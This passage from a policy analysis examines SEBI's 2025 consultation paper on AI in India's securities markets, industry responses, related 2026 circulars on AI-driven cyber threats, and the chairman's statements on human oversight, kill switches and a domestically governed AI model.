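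When nobody can explain a model's outputs, a firm may discover a flaw only after investors have lost money. For example, a model might recommend shares in small companies only because they rose throughout its training data, and keep recommending them in a downturn. SEBI's inspectors would find the flaw just as hard to spot. SEBI suggests detailed documentation, models that people can interpret or tools that help explain them, and human review of outputs.

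Model failure can spread through prices. A trading system that misreads a headline might send many sell orders, and other firms' programs might respond to the falling price by selling too. SEBI suggests stress tests, circuit breakers, kill switches and human oversight. Kill switches are only an option in the paper and are not part of its five principles.

The last risk is that firms supervise their systems poorly and then blame the AI for any losses. If that excuse worked, firms would have less reason to check their tools and investors would bear more of the losses. The sole responsibility rule already removes the excuse. SEBI also suggests staff training, human accountability for AI-driven decisions and testing in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out new systems.

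The table sorts the controls by who could carry them out, which SEBI specifies for only a few of them.

| Risk | Firms | Exchanges | SEBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Sign or watermark AI content; report suspicious activity | Educate investors | Educate investors; receive reports |
| Concentration | Report vendors; use several suppliers | Report their own vendors | Track concentration; designate and monitor critical vendors |
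| Herding and collusion | Use varied models and data | Monitor herding; audit for collusion; run circuit breakers | Audit for collusion across exchanges |
| Lack of explainability | Document models; choose interpretable ones; review outputs | Same for their own models | Make these steps mandatory |
| Model failure | Run stress tests; install kill switches; supervise models | Run circuit breakers | None |
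| Lack of accountability | Make named people accountable; train staff | Same for their own models | Run sandboxes |

A broker cannot detect herding from its own orders or designate a critical vendor, so the wording "may refer" makes little sense for such controls. SEBI writes that exchanges "can be mandated" to monitor herding, so the annexure seems to be partly a list of ideas for later rules.

SEBI suggests human oversight for three of the six risks. For models that firms cannot explain, it suggests mandatory review of outputs. For model failure and for accountability, it suggests "human-in-the-loop" or "human-around-the-loop" arrangements. It does not define "human-around-the-loop", which presumably means that someone supervises the system without approving each output.

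Employees could review 30 share recommendations a day, but not thousands of algorithmic orders a minute. They may also defer to a model's convincing output, a tendency that IOSCO calls automation bias. A more practical approach is to reserve human approval for the riskiest actions. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) describes a recommendation that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents, which can act with little human involvement, must seek approval. SEBI chairman Pandey likewise spoke in November 2026 of human supervision for critical decisions, according to Prokerala's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026).

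### Vendor names and shared models

A list of vendor names could easily fail to show that firms depend on the same model. Suppose four brokers use AI to answer clients' questions. One names a chatbot company as its vendor, another names a research-software company, and a third names a cloud provider. The fourth names no vendor because its own engineers adapted a downloadable model. SEBI would see three vendors and one in-house system, even if all four relied on the same language model.

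*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that firms classify such systems differently. Some describe a vendor's model they have modified as "third-party", while others call it "internally developed". The report also divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure such as cloud services, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. A vendor's name may show only who supplies the application.

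The same problem weakens SEBI's suggestion that firms use several suppliers. A broker with two chatbot vendors gains little protection if both rent the same model, and two different models can still fail together if they run on the same cloud service. Brokers that run copies of one downloadable model on their own servers would still share any flaw in the model, though they would not share an outage.

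SEBI could solve much of this by asking firms about each layer of their AI systems. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked firms separately for their top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The FSB reports that the three leading model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. It also suggests counting how many institutions use each widely used pre-trained model. Indian firms already tell SEBI, or the bodies it designates to collect reports, who built each AI system, so SEBI could add questions about the underlying model, its version and where it runs to the existing form. SEBI could also draw on IOSCO's supervisory toolkit of May 2026, which covers dependence on AI providers, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026).

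### Circuit breakers and herding

Circuit breakers, which Indian exchanges already use, limit the effect of herding but do not remove its cause. Suppose 40 funds use the same model, which gives a sell signal when an index falls 3%. Their sales push the fall to 10%, and trading halts. The funds still have the same model and many of the same shares, so if nothing else changes during the halt, the model will give another sell signal when trading resumes.

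The pause still gives fund managers time to override the model, a company time to deny a false report, and other investors time to decide whether the shares are now cheap. But a circuit breaker cannot stop herding that builds slowly. If the 40 funds spend a year buying the same 30 shares, no single day's rise may be large enough to halt trading. The danger appears only when they all want to sell. Kill switches have a different weakness. If every fund switched off its model at once, any buying by those models would stop too.

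Varied models and data would address the cause, but SEBI does not say how it would promote them. Each fund has good reason to choose the best model available, even if that makes the market more fragile.

It is also unclear how serious the problem is. SEBI's description of herding closely follows IOSCO's but omits its warning that the scenario is debated and that there is too little data to assess it fully. Some market participants told IOSCO that models, data and uses would remain diverse enough to prevent herding. In 2025, the FSB found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations were affecting market outcomes, and said direct measures, such as how AI models interact, were not yet available. It cited a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. Those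 links suggest that many traders rely on the same tool, but they do not prove that it makes them trade the same way.

Exchanges would therefore find monitoring difficult. An exchange can detect that 40 funds are selling together, but the funds may be reacting to the same bad news. If SEBI also knew which model each fund used, it could compare those funds with others that received the same news but used different models.

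## Responses to the paper and the wait for final guidelines, July 2025 to December 2026

SEBI stopped taking comments on the paper on 11 July 2025. Almost 17 months later it had not issued final guidelines, and it does not appear to have published the comments or a reply to them. SEBI turned the sole responsibility rule into law within three months of proposing it, though it did not publish the comments on that proposal either.

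The most detailed public response comes from the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data-protection body founded by the technology industry association NASSCOM. The Centre for Law and Economics at Gujarat National Law University shared two of its concerns, the burden on small firms and the limits to removing bias. No submission from a broker, mutual fund or investor group appears to be public, so it is hard to tell what the firms that would do most of the work of carrying out the proposals, or their clients, think of them.

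### Six requests from DSCI

DSCI supported the paper, including its proposals on disclosure to investors, but asked for several changes. It wanted a glossary with separate definitions of "AI/ML models" and "AI/ML systems", because SEBI uses "model" for applications and tools as well. When a broker rents a chatbot, the model is the underlying language model, while the system also includes the broker's instructions, documents and filters. The broker can test the whole system but can hardly audit the model. One advantage of SEBI's loose wording is that a firm cannot escape a duty by calling its product a tool. A glossary could preserve this if it also specified which duties apply to models and which to systems.

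DSCI also wanted a risk-based approach that concentrated audits on high-risk uses. Paragraph 5.1(h) would require an independent audit of every customer-facing system. This would prevent firms from avoiding audits by rating their own systems as low-risk. It would also cover small firms, whose clients can lose as much from bad advice as those of large firms. But SEBI could largely satisfy DSCI while keeping this requirement, because the paper leaves the scope and frequency of audits open. For example, it could require a full audit every year for a model that manages portfolios and a brief one every three years for a chatbot that helps clients find forms.

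DSCI also made a smaller request, to replace "reconstruct" with "simulate" where the paper deals with validating systems. It seems to have been thinking of the proposals on replaying past runs and keeping detailed logs. A firm cannot promise to recreate a language model's output by running the model again, but an investigator needs to know what actually happened. Suppose a chatbot gives a client the wrong deadline for selling her shares. The broker later asks it the same question 100 times and gets the right answer 97 times. The broker can learn from this simulation that the error is rare, but needs the log to confirm that the client received it. The final text could use "reconstruct" for records and "simulate" for tests.

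Paragraph 5.3 proposed that firms store inputs and outputs for five years. In response, DSCI asked for retention periods based on risk, which would ease the burden on smaller firms. Data volume probably depends more on the type of model than on the size of the firm. If a small broker's chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day at 5 kilobytes each, five years of 250 trading days produce 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The broker's main cost would be keeping the conversations secure. A trading model that takes in 50 gigabytes of market data a day would produce 62.5 terabytes over the same period. A uniform retention period is easy to check and helps clients who discover a loss late. SEBI could keep it for client records and shorten it for raw market data, which firms can usually obtain again.

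DSCI wanted firms to reduce bias rather than eliminate it. Paragraph 5.4 would have firms remove biases from their data and treat groups of clients without discrimination, but a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a broker uses a model to decide which clients may buy a risky product. The product suits 500 of its 1,000 experienced clients but only 100 of its 1,000 new ones. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of the suitable clients and 10% of the unsuitable ones. Its error rates are therefore the same for both groups, but it accepts 45% of all experienced clients and only 17% of all new ones.

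| Group | Suitable clients accepted | Unsuitable clients accepted | Share of accepted clients who are unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| New | 80 | 90 | 53% |

The model has the same error rates for both groups, yet more than half of the new clients it accepts should not have the product. The broker could apply a stricter test to new clients, but it would then turn away more of those the product suits. With an imperfect model, the broker cannot equalise both the error rates and the share of accepted clients who should not have the product. "Reduce" is a weak word, though, because a firm could comply with a trivial improvement. SEBI's stricter wording at least puts pressure on firms to explain any bias that remains. IOSCO's phrase, "unjustifiable" biases, would keep that pressure without requiring firms to do something impossible.

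DSCI's last request was for a materiality threshold for reporting incidents, so that minor faults would not be treated the same as major risks. Paragraph 5.5 of the paper relies on existing channels for reporting breaches and technical glitches. Minor faults can still be informative. If 30 brokers report on the same morning that their chatbots gave a few wrong answers, SEBI might discover that they all use the same model. A monthly summary of minor faults would preserve this information with less reporting work.

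SEBI has since changed how firms report cyber incidents. Its *Cyber Suraksha* portal lists a circular of 24 August 2026 that aligns these reports with FIRE, a standard format from the Financial Stability Board. A standard format alone does not determine which incidents are serious enough to report.

### Commentary by lawyers

Parekh (2025), managing partner of the law firm Finsec Law Advisors, described the paper as one of the first measures on AI by an Indian regulator. Maloo (2025), in *From Algorithms to Accountability*, saw it as a sign of growing recognition that AI could transform or disrupt the markets. Maloo also said the proposals included "board-level oversight", but the governance principle assigns oversight to senior management.

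Dewan supported the proposals in an August 2026 column, borrowing Warren Buffett's comparison of excessive risk-taking to Russian roulette, where the odds are usually good but one bad outcome can be catastrophic. Dewan argued that acting early would let India's markets benefit from AI while reducing its risks, and that SEBI has the broad powers it needs. The column describes a graded response, from reporting by mutual funds to a possible framework for the whole market. However, it dates the mutual fund circular to "last year", although SEBI issued it in May 2019, so the response has been much slower than the column suggests.

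Dewan also asked on what basis AI could be accountable for the advice it gives. The sole responsibility rule largely settles this for regulated firms. The final guidelines would still need to address how SEBI would judge whether a firm had supervised the tool properly, which is a harder question.

### Rules on trading algorithms and cyberattacks

SEBI's rules on algorithmic trading by retail investors, in operation since April 2026, cover some of the same tools as the consultation paper. According to the legal publisher Chambers, SEBI's wider framework for algorithmic trading emphasises exchange approval or registration, risk checks and audit trails that make orders traceable. An AI model that places orders for retail clients may therefore already be subject to binding controls.

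On 5 May 2026 SEBI issued a circular on AI tools that find vulnerabilities in software, naming Claude Mythos, a model made by the US company Anthropic, as an example. A broker can use such a tool to fix flaws in its own systems, but an attacker can use one to find the same flaws first. Finsec Law Advisors identifies three risks in the circular. The tools' speed and scale make attackers more likely to find and exploit existing flaws, using the tools may compromise confidential data and the integrity of applications, and one weak point could affect many firms because market participants' systems are connected. *Regulatory Alert May 2026* (2026), from NISM, the training institute that SEBI set up, adds a concern about the reliability of the tools' outputs.

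The circular created a task force called cyber-suraksha.ai, made up of market infrastructure institutions, larger regulated firms and other stakeholders. Its job is to assess threats from AI, help members share intelligence about them and recommend safeguards. Summaries by the legal website TaxGuru, IndiaLaw's *Fortifying the Digital Frontier* and the news agency PTI show that SEBI also told firms to:

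- install security patches immediately;
- test their systems regularly for vulnerabilities, using AI tools where suitable;
- strengthen the security of the interfaces through which programs exchange data;
- monitor their systems continuously;
- follow strict procedures when they change a system;
- work with vendors to install updates on time and assess the risks from AI tools;
- join the Market Security Operations Centre, a monitoring service that the exchanges set up, if they are eligible.

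Fast patching matters because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. If a software company releases a patch on Monday, an attacker's AI tool could compare the old and new versions and work out an attack by Tuesday. A broker that installs patches once a month could then be exposed for weeks.

IndiaLaw says vendors of off-the-shelf software must assess these risks themselves. In practice, a broker would probably have to write this requirement into its contract with the vendor, and a small broker may be unable to negotiate that term.

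According to Telecom Live's *Countering AI-driven cyber threats*, SEBI issued the circular under section 11(1) of the SEBI Act, to be read with its existing cybersecurity framework. Digital Policy Alert's *Securities and Exchange Board issued advisory on emerging advanced AI tools* also classes it as cybersecurity regulation. Brokers must protect themselves against AI-driven cyber threats even if they use no AI, and a broker whose chatbot gives unsuitable advice does not breach the circular by doing so. An August 2026 article in *Chartered Secretary*, the journal of the Institute of Company Secretaries of India, treated the circular as evidence that the 2025 framework was moving to enforcement. The circular does not support this. It overlaps with the 2025 paper on security and vendors, but SEBI could not enforce principles it had not adopted.

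On 16 October 2026 SEBI's portal listed an advisory from CERT-In, India's national cyber incident agency, on AI agents that gain unauthorised access to Indian systems. The advisory is about agents used for attacks, not about how a broker should supervise an agent that serves its clients.

### From optional controls to requirements

Pandey, SEBI's chairman, has given the best indication of how the final guidelines might differ from the paper. Asked about AI-driven trading models in March 2026, he said there had to be "human validation at the end of the day" and that firms could not blame technology (Business Today, 2026). He described the guidelines as a work in progress that SEBI would discuss with the industry and developers.

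In a speech on 12 June, *Navigating Volatility in a New World Order*, Pandey (2026) promised detailed guidelines on the responsible use of AI and called AI with a human in the loop an important part of the five- and ten-year roadmap for market infrastructure institutions. That commitment did not extend to brokers or mutual funds.

Pandey, the SEBI chairman, went further in a speech on 19 August at the capital markets conference of FICCI, a business association. Outlook Money's *Sebi to Issue AI/ML Guidelines for Capital Markets* quotes him saying that the framework "shall require" kill switches, humans in the loop and data controls. In November, he linked human oversight specifically to critical decisions, according to Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026).

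The table compares these statements with the paper.

| Subject | June 2025 paper | Pandey's statements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Suggested control for three market-wide risks | Required, with a focus on critical decisions |
| Kill switch | Suggested control for model failure | Required |
| Disclosure | Firms "should" tell clients about uses that may directly affect them | Part of the guidelines |
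| Responsibility | Vendor's service counts as the firm's own | Firm fully responsible for in-house and third-party tools |
| Tiers | Lighter duties for internal uses | Tiered approach, without stated criteria |
| IOSCO's supervisory toolkit | Not yet published | SEBI is working to implement it |
| Domestic AI model | No proposal | SEBI is studying whether it is feasible |

The clearest change is on human review, which the paper treated mostly as optional. By August 2026, Pandey was describing it as a requirement of the framework. The November statement may have limited this requirement to critical decisions, or may only have explained why human review is required.

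Either way, SEBI would need to define a critical decision and say when the human must act. For example, a broker might use a model to freeze accounts that appear to have been hacked. If an employee must approve each freeze, a thief may have time to sell the client's shares. If the model acts alone, it may lock an honest client out while prices are falling. A sensible rule might let the model freeze the account at once but require an employee to review the case within, say, 15 minutes. That arrangement could count as "human oversight", but it would not meet a strict human-in-the-loop rule, which requires approval before the model acts.

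A mandatory kill switch could also expose a gap in the lighter tier, which drops the requirement for a fallback plan. If an exchange shut down a faulty surveillance model, it would stop the false alerts but might have no other way to detect manipulation until it repaired the model.

It is less clear whether the duty to tell clients about AI has become firmer. In a story carried by Prokerala, the news agency IANS reported that the guidelines would include "mandatory disclosures", but PTI's story in Business Standard mentions only disclosures. Neither quotes Pandey directly on this point, so "mandatory" may be IANS's own word.

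IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026) quotes remarks on responsibility that only restate the sole responsibility rule. Pandey gave no details of the data controls. In the chairman's statement with its annual report, published in August 2026, SEBI described data as a "second layer of infrastructure" as critical as exchanges and depositories. This suggests that SEBI sees data as more than a privacy matter.

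In June Pandey said SEBI would integrate IOSCO's toolkit into its AI strategy for regulated firms. By 28 October SEBI was working to implement the toolkit, according to Business Standard's *Sebi exploring India-specific AI model for securities market oversight* (2026). IOSCO wrote the toolkit for supervisors, so firms would have new duties only if SEBI turned the toolkit's questions into rules.

### A domestically governed AI model

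In the October speech, Pandey also said SEBI was exploring an AI model for the securities market that India could build and govern itself, because of concerns about the confidentiality and availability of the most advanced models. It could be a form of digital public infrastructure, a shared system that many organisations can use. On 20 November Pandey said the work was in its "initial stages", according to Business Standard's *Sebi studies domestic AI model to make regulatory tools cheaper, safer* (2026). A committee was asking market participants whether they could develop the model together, and examining safeguards against risks such as hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce.

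In November, SEBI Chairman Tuhin Pandey spoke of making "AI-based regulatory tools" secure and affordable, especially for smaller firms. Such a tool might help a small broker check its advertisements or prepare a compliance report. The headline of VCCircle's *SEBI weighs domestic AI model for securities trading, says Chairman Tuhin Pandey* (2026), by contrast, suggests a model that trades.

A shared model would make small brokers less dependent on technology companies whose terms they cannot negotiate, a problem raised in the 2025 paper. But it could worsen the concentration risk that SEBI warned about in the same paper. If 500 brokers used the same model for compliance, one flaw could cause all of them to miss the same breach. Under Regulation 16C, a broker would apparently remain solely responsible for relying on a wrong answer, even if its regulator had promoted the model.

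### Status in early December 2026

In August Pandey said SEBI would issue the guidelines "shortly" (News Arena India, 2026), and in mid-November he was still promising them soon. Business Today reported on 21 November 2026 that SEBI was still preparing them, and no later report gives their status. SEBI does not appear to have issued a final circular or made a board decision by 5 December.
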